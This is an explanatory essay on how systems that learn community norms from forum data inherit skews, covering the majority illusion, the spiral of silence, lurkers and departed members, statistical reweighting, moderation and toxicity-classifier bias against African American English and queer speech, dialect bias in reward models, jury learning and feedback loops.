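In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) put more of the blame on the platforms. They argue that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than norms offline, and that people who encounter them form false beliefs about what others accept. Van Bavel (2026), in *Inside the Funhouse Mirror*, makes the same argument about political opinions. The studies by Lee and colleagues confirm that people hold these false beliefs, but only partly support this explanation for them.

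In the third study, correcting the belief with the true figures helped participants judge more accurately how little other Americans want harmful content to spread, but it did not make them less cynical about people in general. Moderators could try a similar correction by telling members what share of the forum writes blunt replies.

A system that learns from posts can also mistake many posts for many people. The density formula in DGRO has no term for a reply's author, so forty replies from one person count as much as one reply from each of forty people.

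### How a rare view can look like the majority

People can misjudge a community even when everyone posts equally often, because some members have a much larger audience. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, trace this to the friendship paradox, the fact that most people have fewer friends than their friends have. A popular person appears on many people's lists of friends, and a loner appears on few. In a network of mutual links,

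q(k) = k × p(k) / ⟨k⟩

where p(k) is the fraction of people who have k links, ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links, and q(k) is the fraction of link ends that belong to people with k links. This is the signal-share formula with links in place of posts. If 5 per cent of members hold a certain view and have ten times the average number of links, half of everyone's links lead to them.

Lerman and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network of 14 people, three of whom have some trait. When the three are well connected, all 11 of the others find that at least half of their neighbours have it. When a different three people in the same network have the trait, none of the others find this. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives a similar example from a well-known network of 34 karate-club members. If eight particular members hold an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 see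 it in at least half of their friends.

To estimate how many people in a larger network see a false majority, Lerman and colleagues treat each neighbour as a separate draw. If each of a person's k neighbours has the trait with probability P, the chance that more than half of them have it is

Σ C(k, n) × Pⁿ × (1 − P)ᵏ⁻ⁿ, summed over every n greater than k/2

where C(k, n) is the number of ways to choose n neighbours out of k. They let P vary with k, because popular people may link mainly to one another or mainly to less popular ones, and average the result over everyone. If P is 0.3, a person with three neighbours sees a false majority 22 per cent of the time, but a person with 11 neighbours only 8 per cent of the time. Members with few contacts are therefore the easiest to mislead.

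In simulated networks of 10,000 people in which 5 per cent had the trait, between 60 and 80 per cent could see it in most of their neighbours. This happened only when a few people had very many links and the trait was concentrated among them. The effect was stronger when popular people linked mostly to unpopular ones. In a real network of political blogs, when only 20 per cent of blogs had the trait, it was present in most of the neighbours of up to 60 or 70 per cent of blogs. The effect was smaller in the other two real networks, one of users of the news site Digg and one of physicists who had written papers together.

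Lerman and colleagues used real links in those three networks but made up the opinions, assigning the trait to nodes themselves and then moving it towards the better-connected ones. They showed how large the illusion could be but didn't measure how often people experience it.

A platform that knows the links and the opinions can count the people who are misled. Working out in advance whether any arrangement of opinions could mislead most of a given network is much harder. *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks* (2025) cites a proof by Grandi and colleagues that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

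The illusion is probably more relevant to Twitter or VKontakte, where people follow accounts, than to Reddit. Glenski and colleagues looked for friendships on Reddit by checking who replied to whom, and found that more than 99.9 per cent of comments answered somebody the commenter had never answered before. The illusion doesn't bias a system that counts every post once, but it can still change what the system counts, because people who think a rare habit is normal may adopt it.

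### Why people keep minority views to themselves

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory holds that people are less willing to express an opinion when they think most others disagree, because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the opinion look even rarer, so more of the people who share it keep quiet.

An archive of posts doesn't show who stayed silent, so Zhao and colleagues surveyed members of political subreddits. They first needed topics that members considered acceptable to discuss but might still avoid. GPT-4 proposed 40 topics, with two opposing views on each. The researchers discarded the unclear ones, and 46 active members of r/politics and r/worldnews checked the rest for relevance, which left 30. The researchers then drew 11 of these at random, including abortion rights, military spending and affirmative action.

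As a further check, 63 other members saw each generated topic alongside four from real threads and picked the one they thought least likely to appear in the forum. They chose the generated topic 18.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

In the main survey, participants chose the view they agreed with and estimated how widely the rest of the subreddit shared it. They then imagined a thread on the topic where nobody had yet expressed that view, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to post it from their main account and to upvote it if somebody else posted it. The table counts answers above 4 as willing. A view is a majority view if the participant thought most of the subreddit shared it, and a minority view otherwise.

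| | Majority views | Minority views |
|---|---|---|
| Would post | 52.8% or 47.2% | 27.9% |
| Would upvote | 83.0% | 65.4% |

The paper gives both figures for posting majority views, but they add up to 100, so one is presumably the share who would not post. Whichever figure is correct, people were much less willing to post a view they thought unpopular. Their willingness was about three quarters of a point lower on the 7-point scale after the researchers controlled for factors such as personality, strength of agreement and how often people normally post.

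The gap in upvoting was smaller, as one would expect, since votes are anonymous. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) in the controlled analysis, which the researchers had not planned before collecting the data. Participants would upvote about half of the minority views that they would not post, so votes reflect some opinions that do not appear in comments.

The effect on the signal in the invented forum is easy to estimate if members of A think they are in the majority, members of B think they are in the minority, and both groups behave as the participants said they would.

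| What the system counts | B's share of the signal |
|---|---|
| Members, each counted once | 30% |
| Upvotes | 25% |
| Comments | 18% or 20%, depending on the figure for majority views |

A developer who is worried about silent minorities therefore has some reason to prefer votes to replies.

These are statements about an imagined thread, though, and people may behave differently in a real one. The final sample was also small, with 439 responses from 58 people in 12 subreddits. Judging by the paper's average scores, only about a quarter of the responses, a little over 100, concerned minority views. The researchers also asked each person only once, so they measured the reluctance that could start a spiral but not the spiral itself, which would require following a forum over time.

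The results also depend on people's beliefs about the majority, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Modeling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system* describes an opposite tendency, called false consensus, in which people assume that others share their opinion. People in a small group may therefore speak freely, while people in a large group who think they are outnumbered stay silent.

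Zhao and colleagues found that people were less willing to post minority views in subreddits where moderators removed more posts, contrary to what the researchers expected, and more willing in subreddits that participants considered diverse. Both findings are correlations, and strict moderators may simply be more common in hostile forums. Still, removals could lower B's share of the signal in two ways, by removing B's posts and by making the rest of the group less likely to write.

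### Readers who never post and members who have left

Most members of most online communities are lurkers, who read without posting. Some are afraid to post, but Zhao and colleagues mention others who just want to learn about a topic, or who see that somebody has already said what they think. Two silent members may therefore hold opposite views of the same thread, so a system cannot treat silence as agreement or dissent.

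Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment*, studied why people take part by randomly assigning 520 Americans to six private Reddit communities. The participants discussed 20 political issues over four weeks and completed weekly surveys, so the researchers also had answers from people who never commented. According to the Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*, those who received more upvotes than downvotes tended to take part more afterwards. This is another correlation, since people who write well may both collect upvotes and enjoy writing. If upvotes are part of the cause, members whose style is already popular will write more and gain a larger share of the signal.

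The Max Planck Society also suggests limiting how many comments very active users can post. By the formula, if the busy tenth could post only 5 times as often as the rest instead of 20, its share of comments would fall from 69 to 36 per cent. A developer can get a similar result without restricting anyone by counting each author once, however much they write.

Counting authors works well for people who post rarely. If every member of B writes a reply every two months, almost all will have at least one visible reply after a year, and B will again make up about 30 per cent of the authors. But B would write just as many replies if half its members posted monthly and the other half never posted. In that case, counting authors for ten years would still miss the 150 members who never post.

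Members who have left are harder still to include. Suppose the forum once had 500 members in B, and 200 of them left because they were tired of blunt replies. A perfect survey of the remaining 1,000 would show that 70 per cent endorse directness, compared with 58 per cent of the original 1,200. Zhao and colleagues cite research by Duguay finding that long-standing active users of a subreddit express more uniform opinions than newcomers. Departures like these could explain that uniformity, but so could members gradually adopting each other's views.

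Only some former members have a claim to be counted when a system learns a community's norms. A member of a weight-loss forum who reached her target weight and lost interest may not care how it answers newcomers now, but someone who left because of those answers probably does. Her departure is better evidence of disapproval than a downvote would have been. An archive of accepted replies doesn't record why either of them left. It may also omit what they wrote while they were active, since some datasets, including Stanford's collection of Reddit preferences, leave out comments by deleted users.

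### Giving rare voices more weight

Statisticians have a standard correction for groups that are under-represented in a sample. Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each observation by 1/p, where p is the probability that a person of that kind appears in the data. The estimated share of members who endorse direct replies is then

m̂ = Σ (x_i / p_i) / Σ (1 / p_i), summed over every visible reply i

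where x_i is 1 for a direct reply and 0 for a gentle one. A person who appears with probability p, and counts 1/p times when she does, counts exactly once on average.

In the invented forum, take a month in which everyone in A writes one reply and half of B's members do. Each member of A has a 0.9 chance of leaving a visible reply. For a member of B, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The weights are therefore 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for A and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for B:

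- A: 630 replies × 1.11 = 700
- B: 120 replies × 2.5 = 300

This recovers the true 70 to 30 split from data with an 84 to 16 split. A developer could use the same weights in DGRO by multiplying each kernel value by the weight of the reply's author. The correction removes the exclusion but not the amplification, because direct replies would still outnumber gentle ones by 700 to 300 and could still win almost every comparison.

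Weighting reduces precision somewhat, because the estimate relies more heavily on fewer people. Here the 750 visible replies are about as informative as 655 equally weighted ones, only a small loss. But if only 1 per cent of B's members left a visible reply, three people would stand in for 300, each with a weight of 100. One joke or fake account could then shift the estimate by 10 points.

The bigger difficulty is that the developer has to know the probabilities. The archive's 120 replies from B could equally have come from a group of 300 people who each appear with probability 0.4 or a group of 600 who each appear with probability 0.2.

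| Assumed probability for B | Weight | Estimated size of B | Estimated share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (same as A) | 1.11 | 133 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 200 | 22% |
| 0.4 (correct) | 2.5 | 300 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 600 | 46% |

Better records of what people read would help a little. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, reports that Oswald and colleagues recommend showing users how often people view a post as well as how often they share it. View counts indicate how many people read without responding, but not which group those readers belong to.

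Even correct participation rates are not enough if a group's active members differ from its silent ones. A developer rarely knows who belongs to A or B, and has to group members by something visible, such as how long ago they joined. Suppose that there are 300 newcomers, and 200 prefer gentle replies while 100 prefer direct ones. Those who prefer gentle replies feel outnumbered, so only 30 per cent of them leave a visible reply, compared with 60 per cent of the others. The archive then contains 60 replies of each kind from newcomers.

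The overall rate for newcomers is 120 out of 300, or 0.4, so the correct weight for the group is again 2.5. Applying it gives the right total but splits it into 150 newcomers for gentle replies and 150 for direct ones, instead of 200 and 100. The split is wrong because weighting by group assumes that opinion doesn't affect who speaks within the group. The spiral of silence theory describes this effect, so it predicts that the correction will fail on the opinions people are most afraid to express.

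For people who have left and lurkers who will never write, the probability of replying is zero. Their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined, and there is no reply to apply it to. This violates the condition statisticians call positivity, which requires that everyone the estimate is supposed to cover has some chance of appearing in the data.

The developer can still calculate upper and lower bounds on support for directness. If 200 people have left and nothing is known about their views, between 700 and 900 of the 1,200 people who ever belonged supported directness. That is 58 to 75 per cent, a majority in either case. If 500 of 1,000 current members never post, and 350 of the other 500 endorse direct replies, support among current members could be anywhere from 35 to 85 per cent, and the developer cannot tell from the archive which reply most members prefer.

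Using a language model to fill in the missing opinions is risky. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, asked 11 models how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb and compared the answers with those of 100 American annotators. All 11 came closest to annotators under 40, and eight came closest to those earning $75,000 to $100,000. The demographic groups were small, and the tests date from August 2024, so newer models may do better. Galatolo and Beloucif report a more basic problem. When they asked five models, with up to 14 billion parameters, to label the HH-RLHF comparisons, none did better than chance.

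The remaining option is an anonymous poll, which would have to include people who only read. Some of them might still hide their real preferences, as *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns, and others would not answer. If moderators invite 300 members and 60 reply, those 60 may well be the people who write most of the posts, so a second message to the other 240 would be more useful than another year of archived posts.

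## How moderation records filter out dialects and identities

In the invented weight-loss forum, moderators left up 90 per cent of group A's replies but only 80 per cent of group B's. A poll can show what B's members endorse, but it does not restore the removed replies. Developers often train the next filter on the same archive. Reddit, for example, trains its harassment filter partly on moderators' past actions.

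A biased judgement about a single post can become a learned norm in five steps:

1. A reader or an automatic tool flags the post.
2. A moderator, or an annotator paid to rate comments, decides whether it is acceptable.
3. The decision becomes a label, usually without the reasons for it.
4. A classifier trains on many such labels and applies the pattern to posts that nobody has judged.
5. The posts it removes are missing from the next record, along with any that their authors no longer bother to write.

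Even-handed moderators can still produce a skewed record. Suppose readers flag 20 per cent of group A's replies and 40 per cent of group B's, because most readers belong to A and find B's manner odd. If the moderators then remove half of each group's flagged replies, A loses 10 per cent of its replies and B loses 20 per cent.

### Three explanations for a gap in removals

Moderators might also remove more replies from B's members because those members break the rules more often. Or the moderators may lack context that would show a reply is harmless, such as that the two people are old friends who tease each other. The table uses invented numbers per 1,000 replies to show how each explanation could account for the forum's figures.

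| | Rule-breaking replies removed | Harmless replies removed | Harmless replies removed if moderators know the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Group B, biased judgement | 60 | 140 | 140 |
| Group B, missing context | 60 | 140 | 40 |
| Group B, more rule-breaking | 160 | 40 | 40 |

B loses 200 replies in every case, so a researcher cannot tell from a log of removals which explanation is right. People other than the moderators, ideally ones who know how B's members talk, need to judge which of the removed replies broke a rule. If most did, B does break the rules more often. If most did not, the moderators can judge the same replies again with the context supplied, and any errors that remain point to bias. Researchers can also work without the archive by comparing the verdicts on two versions of one message that differ only in dialect. Because the content is the same,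 a difference in rule-breaking cannot explain a difference in the verdicts.

The rules themselves may also be at fault. If B's members swear affectionately and the forum bans swearing, even moderators who apply the ban carefully and accurately will remove more of B's replies.

In 2021, Oliver Haimson and colleagues surveyed social media users about content removals, 207 in one study and 909 in another. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than other participants. Conservatives' removed posts often broke platform rules, such as those against hate speech or misinformation. Transgender and Black participants more often described losing posts about their identity or about racism that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. Higher removal rates can therefore have different causes in different groups, though this evidence depends on people's own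 accounts of what they posted.

### Whose judgement becomes the label

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, tested whether it matters who labels the training data. They used about 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten paid workers. Of the workers, 55.6 per cent said they were men and 28.6 per cent said they were women. The researchers trained 30 simple classifiers on word counts, ten with men's ratings, ten with women's and ten with a balanced mix. They then tested the classifiers on new comments, treating either men's or women's ratings as correct. The table gives the share of toxic comments the classifiers caught.

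| Training ratings | Judged by men's ratings | Judged by women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 46% | 42% |
| Women's | 47% | 43% |

Changing who labelled the training data made a difference of 1 point, while changing who judged the results made a difference of 4. Even the classifiers trained on women's ratings matched men's judgements better than women's. The classifiers missed more of the comments that women considered toxic. Binns and colleagues describe the mismatch as more false positives for women, meaning harmless comments wrongly flagged, but their figures show no such gap.

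Some of the 4 points may be noise. The researchers drew ten ratings per comment from each gender at random, with repeats allowed, and most comments had fewer female raters. A "women's verdict" could be three people's ratings counted several times, which would make it more erratic and harder to predict. Binns and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of method and do not generalise about gender.

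Annotators' beliefs may affect their toxicity ratings more than their gender does. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people with stronger racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic than other annotators did, and African American English as more toxic. The paper also examined the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Its scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators with stronger racist beliefs than to those of other annotators.

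### Accurate labels can still mislead a classifier

A classifier can learn a false rule even when every label is correct. Words like "gay" appear disproportionately often in abusive comments, so the classifier generalises and treats the words themselves as signs of abuse. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues published an evaluation of Jigsaw's own models, which scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that few commercial providers publish such failures.

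Suppose 10 per cent of training comments are abusive, so the odds of abuse are 1 to 9. The word "gay" appears in 100 comments, 60 of them abusive, which gives odds of 60 to 40. A classifier that counts words learns that "gay" multiplies the odds of abuse by 13.5, even though no annotator made a mistake. Dixon and colleagues addressed this problem by adding harmless examples that contain the identity terms. With 500 of them, the odds for "gay" become 60 to 540, or 1 to 9, so the word no longer raises the odds of abuse.

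This works for words that a developer thinks of checking, but it is harder to apply to a dialect, whose markers include grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that classifiers may learn and amplify a false link between African American English and abuse even when their training data is annotated perfectly.

### African American English

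In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets, so the annotations were biased before anyone trained a model on them. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect, or tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, as offensive compared with other tweets.

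Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019) trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets and applied them to tweets in African American and Standard American English. With all five sets, the classifiers tended to flag tweets in African American English more often, by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6 according to a later summary of the results.

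Such ratios could reflect real differences in content between tweets in the two dialects. False-positive rates are more informative because they measure how often a classifier flags tweets that annotators considered harmless. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* cites research from 2019 in which this rate reached 46 per cent for African American English. The true rate could be higher if the annotators were biased, because flagging a harmless tweet that they had wrongly labelled offensive does not count as an error.

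Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment that showed annotators the same tweets with different accompanying information. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. This is good evidence that missing context affects labels, but the lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate, since some annotators may hesitate to criticise a tweet once they suspect its author is Black. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) cautions that such prompts can also feed annotators' implicit biases.

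These studies usually have to estimate dialect as well. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for instance, uses a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets, to estimate the probability that a tweet belongs to each of four categories. Errors in these estimates can obscure a real gap or create a false one. The tweets by self-identified African Americans are valuable because they do not depend on such estimates.

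### Using a community's own language as the standard

Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Suum Cuique*, replaced the dialect estimate with a model of how each community writes. Their reasoning, which resembles that of DGRO, is that communities discourage language they find offensive, so whatever their members say often is presumably acceptable to them. They trained five classifiers on Reddit comments to recognise the language of African American, South Asian, Hispanic, Native American and Hawaiian forums. They then measured how many of the texts that annotators had labelled offensive, hateful, abusive or sexist closely resembled each community's ordinary language, a share that would ideally be near zero.

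The African American share ranged from 4.9 per cent in a set of Wikipedia comments to 45.5 per cent in a set of tweets labelled sexist. Bias was largest against African Americans in seven of ten datasets according to the abstract, and in eight according to the introduction. In the results section, the African American share is more than one standard deviation above the average for the five communities in six datasets, and just short of that in a seventh. The three existing offensive-language classifiers that the researchers tested, including Perspective, were also most biased against African Americans. South Asians came second across the datasets overall, and had the highest share of any community in a set of posts from the social network Gab.

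The definition of "closely resembled" weakens these results. Each classifier was trained to distinguish one community's comments from those of the other four, and its training data included no comments from the rest of Reddit. So a classifier could label anyone's crude insult as African American language if it looked more like comments from the 11 African American forums than comments from, say, the one Hawaiian forum.

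In a small follow-up, Khalid and colleagues asked two members of each of two communities to judge comments that were typical of the community but that offensive-language classifiers had flagged with high confidence.

| | Both members rejected the flag | Both agreed with it | They disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian, 78 comments | 60 | 3 | 15 |
| African American, 80 comments | 27 | 31 | 22 |

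The South Asian members overruled the classifiers on most comments, including a biryani complaint that contained a swear word. Together, the African American members accepted slightly more flags than they rejected. Two people cannot represent a community, but they found many comments offensive that were typical of their forums, which is a warning for DGRO as well. Khalid and colleagues propose using the method modestly, to send a removal for review when the text is typical of its author's community.

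### Reclaimed slurs and the missing author

The same sentence containing a slur can be friendly from one person and abusive from another. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes an earlier test of four moderation models on harmless sentences. The models correctly classified almost all the sentences with harmless swearing, but only about 18 to 40 per cent of those in which people used a slur for their own group without hostility. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

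In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested how an author's identity affects whether the same text is judged harmful. They turned tweets by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates and filled each with eight different slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged the results twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, then that the author did not. They considered 15.5 per cent of the posts harmful in the first case and 82.4 per cent in the second, a difference that a moderator who sees only the text cannot reproduce.

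The researchers then tested two toxicity classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, and three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that were harmful with the share of harmful posts that the model flagged. On posts whose wording clearly showed that the author belonged to the group, no model scored above 0.24. Cohen, in the university news article *Flagged for Being Queer*, takes this to mean that the models were right less than 24 per cent of the time. F1 does not measure that, because its formula leaves out harmless posts that a model correctly left unflagged, and almost all of these posts were harmless.

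The reported figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, so we can estimate how often the language models wrongly flagged the rest.

| Model | Text only | Told that the author is a group member | Also given worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 35% | unclear |
| LLaMA 2 | 45% | 45% | 15% |
| Mistral | 28% | 11% | 5% |

The last figure for GPT-3.5 is unclear because its published scores are inconsistent. For the other two models, context and worked examples removed most of the false alarms, though Mistral's F1 score in that condition was only 0.24. Mistral also missed about two thirds of the few harmful posts. Missing context therefore explains much of the over-flagging in this test, but not the errors that models made when the wording already identified the author.

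The test overstates how often moderation systems fail on ordinary queer speech, because the researchers chose tweets that Detoxify had already rated highly toxic. The three language models are also several generations old. Another study by Dorn, which Cohen describes, covered a broader range of tweets. Non-binary users received fewer likes and retweets than men and women, and their tweets got higher toxicity scores. A system that learns from both likes and removals could therefore undercount non-binary users in both.

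Platforms could ask users about their identity to supply the missing context, but many people have good reason not to tell a platform that they are transgender. Hartmann and colleagues note that the risk of collecting such information falls on the people least able to bear it.

### The same filters in language-model training data

This filtering begins before anyone tunes a language model on a community's preferences. Developers collect text from the web, discard what they consider harmful or badly written, and train the model on the rest. The model learns nothing from the discarded text, so a forum that later adapts the model starts with that gap.

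The crudest filter is a blocklist, which removes any page containing a listed word without a moderator judging or labelling the page. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web pages that Google had filtered using a list of obscene and offensive terms. The filter had removed about 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6 per cent in white-aligned English. It had also removed many pages that mentioned being gay or lesbian, some of which were neither sexual nor offensive.

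Other filters select for quality. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the one that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and published their results in 2022. The filter selects web pages that resemble a set of reference texts, including books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. When the researchers applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers, it gave higher scores to those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores did not track other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy, though newspapers from these schools may be better edited. Upvotes meant to rank links for Reddit's own users therefore helped determine how the filter scored writing by teenagers who may never have used the site.

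Developers have also used Perspective to filter training text. Hartmann and colleagues name Google and DeepMind among those that removed the text it flagged. Perspective disproportionately flags African American English, reclaimed slurs and LGBTQ content, so the filter removes a larger share of such text than of other text. Researchers then often used Perspective to grade the finished models. A model that had lost the ability to write African American English would look safer in such a test, so the test could not reveal what the filter had removed.

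### Dialect in reward models

Preference training may not correct these biases, because reward models can have biases of their own. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They used both the original mainstream English and a machine translation into African American English. On the translations, the models' accuracy in choosing the better response was 4 percentage points lower on average. In one case, someone asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model preferred a refusal in mainstream English, but in the translated version it preferred the response that gave the PIN away.

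All 17 reward models also scored mainstream English higher than the translations into African American English. The quality of the translations may partly explain this, since speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of texts from one translation tool at only about 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues instead used 2,365 pairs written by people or transcribed from their speech, 11 of the 17 models gave the African American version the higher average score, though two of these differences were not statistically significant. However, the models scored these texts without any prompt, which weakens the comparison. It therefore remains uncertain whether reward models generally penalise the dialect as people actually write it.

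Matched pairs of texts isolate the effect of dialect only if nothing else differs between the versions. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) examined a widely used set of paired tweets and found that the dataset's instructions also asked translators to change vocabulary and formality. A model biased towards formal writing could then appear prejudiced against a dialect.

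With that caution, matched pairs can also reveal what a model associates with a speaker. For a trait such as "brilliant", the association score is

q = average of log [ P(trait | African American version) / P(trait | standard version) ]

where each P is the probability that the model gives the trait when describing the speaker. If "brilliant" has a probability of 1 per cent after one version and 2 per cent after the other, that pair contributes −0.69. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured these scores before and after preference training, using several training methods and datasets. The overall pattern hardly changed, even when they translated the preference data into African American English. In their main model, the pattern was not simply hostile, because the dialect attracted both very favourable and very unfavourable traits.

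Models may also steer conversations away from a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight models preferred standard continuations even after a passage in African American English. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", triggered this preference most strongly. If such a model replied to posts in a forum, the forum's next archive would contain a larger share of standard English even if moderators removed nothing.

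### After Perspective

The Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers users no direct help with moving to another service. At its peak the API handled 500 million requests a day, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. They have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts so researchers can keep studying them.

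Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or how they worked, so outsiders can show that Perspective over-flags a dialect, but not whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused it. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. If the measured bias changes over time, the cause could therefore be a change in the tool rather than in the people whose posts it scored.

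Language models are the obvious replacements. On the support forum for Discourse, a program for running online communities, a user asked in *Discourse Google Perspective API* about switching to them and was told to do so. Many of these models accept a written policy and can take surrounding messages into account, which could reduce errors from missing context. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, is less promising because it is trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic regardless of tone or intention.

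Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a list of keywords to two current language models built for moderation, in 11 languages. The test sentences shared offensive words but differed in whether they attacked anyone. A system passed in a language if it separated the harmful sentences from the harmless ones about as well as an individual native speaker. The systems failed in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

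The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, which widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages. Two of the three authors work for the vendor Tuteliq, which may have an interest in showing that existing tools fall short, though the test sentences are public.

They also found that a language the system reads badly can look the most fairly treated when a report gives only false positives. A system that never flags anything in Hindi has no false positives in that language, but it also gives Hindi speakers no protection from abuse. Reports therefore need to give the error rates for harmless and harmful posts together. Lowering the sensitivity for a dialect would reduce wrongful removals but let through more abuse aimed at its speakers.

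### Choosing a jury

If annotators disagree because they belong to different groups, a developer can keep their separate ratings and decide openly whose views should count. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name jury learning. Their model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, for example 12 people of whom four are Black women. The system then draws matching annotators from the data, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It repeats the draw many times so that the result does not depend on one jury. When practitioners chose their own juries in a field evaluation, the verdict changed for 14 per cent of the comments.

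Jury learning can reduce the effect of an unrepresentative pool of annotators. It also makes explicit the choice of whose judgements count, which is hidden in an ordinary classifier that relies on whoever happened to label the data. But someone still has to choose the jury. If 20 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B would accept a particular reply in the invented forum, the verdict could depend on how many jurors come from each group.

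| Jury | Expected votes to keep the reply | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8 from A, 4 from B | 4.8 | Remove |
| 6 from A, 6 from B | 6 | Tie |
| 4 from A, 8 from B | 7.2 | Keep |

Allocating seats in proportion to membership would produce the first jury and let A's judgement decide how B may speak. Giving B most of the seats is easier to defend when B's members are talking to each other than when one of them is talking to someone from A. The predictions also require enough ratings from B, and a group that is rare among annotators may not supply them.

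Even a predicted jury made up entirely of community members would still lack context about who was speaking. Dorn and colleagues' annotators all belonged to the community whose speech they were judging, yet the share of posts they considered harmful rose from 15.5 to 82.4 per cent when they imagined a different author.

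## How feedback loops enlarge an initial skew

Group B makes up 30 per cent of the invented forum but supplies only 16 per cent of its visible replies in one month, because its members post less often and moderators remove more of what they write. If a system learns from those replies and then influences what members read and write, B's share of visible replies may be smaller the next month.

### The loop and its growth condition

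In a feedback loop, a system's output shapes the behaviour from which it next learns. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, divide the loop into three stages:

1. The platform records what its members do.
2. The system learns from that record.
3. The system decides what members see, which affects what they do next.

In the second stage alone, preference training can turn a 70 per cent majority into almost all of a system's replies. The skew can then grow again in the third stage each time the system retrains.

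A simple model tracks the odds of A's replies to B's in the signal and raises them to a fixed power, k, in every round:

odds in the next round = (odds in this round)ᵏ

B's 16 per cent corresponds to odds of 84 to 16 against B, or 5.25 to 1. The table shows B's share of the signal for three values of k.

| Round | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 21% | 16% | 12% |
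| 2 | 26% | 16% | 8% |
| 3 | 30% | 16% | 5% |

The skew grows if k is above 1. If k is below 1, the skew shrinks, but towards an even split rather than B's share of the membership. With k at 0.8, B reaches its fair share of 30 per cent in the third round and then exceeds it.

If the system raises the odds in the signal to the power a, and members' next replies raise the odds in the system's output to the power b, then k = a × b. Preference training with a penalty strength (β) of 0.5 and a neutral starting model gives a = 2. The skew then grows only if b is above 0.5, so a system that exaggerates the skew can be harmless if members hardly react to it.

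This model leaves out members' own tastes, which may limit how far the skew grows. Suppose the system writes only direct replies, a quarter of members' replies each month copy its style, and the rest follow the original 84 to 16 split. Gentle replies fall to 12 per cent in the first month (0.75 × 16) and stay there. In the model without tastes, with k at 1.2, they would fall below 0.01 per cent by the tenth round. How large the skew becomes therefore depends heavily on whether people's tastes change along with what they see.

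The signal can also shift even if no member writes differently. If members write 100 replies, 16 of them gentle, and the forum's bot adds 50 direct ones, the share of gentle replies in the archive falls from 16 to 11 per cent. Developers can prevent this by labelling the bot's posts and leaving them out of the training data.

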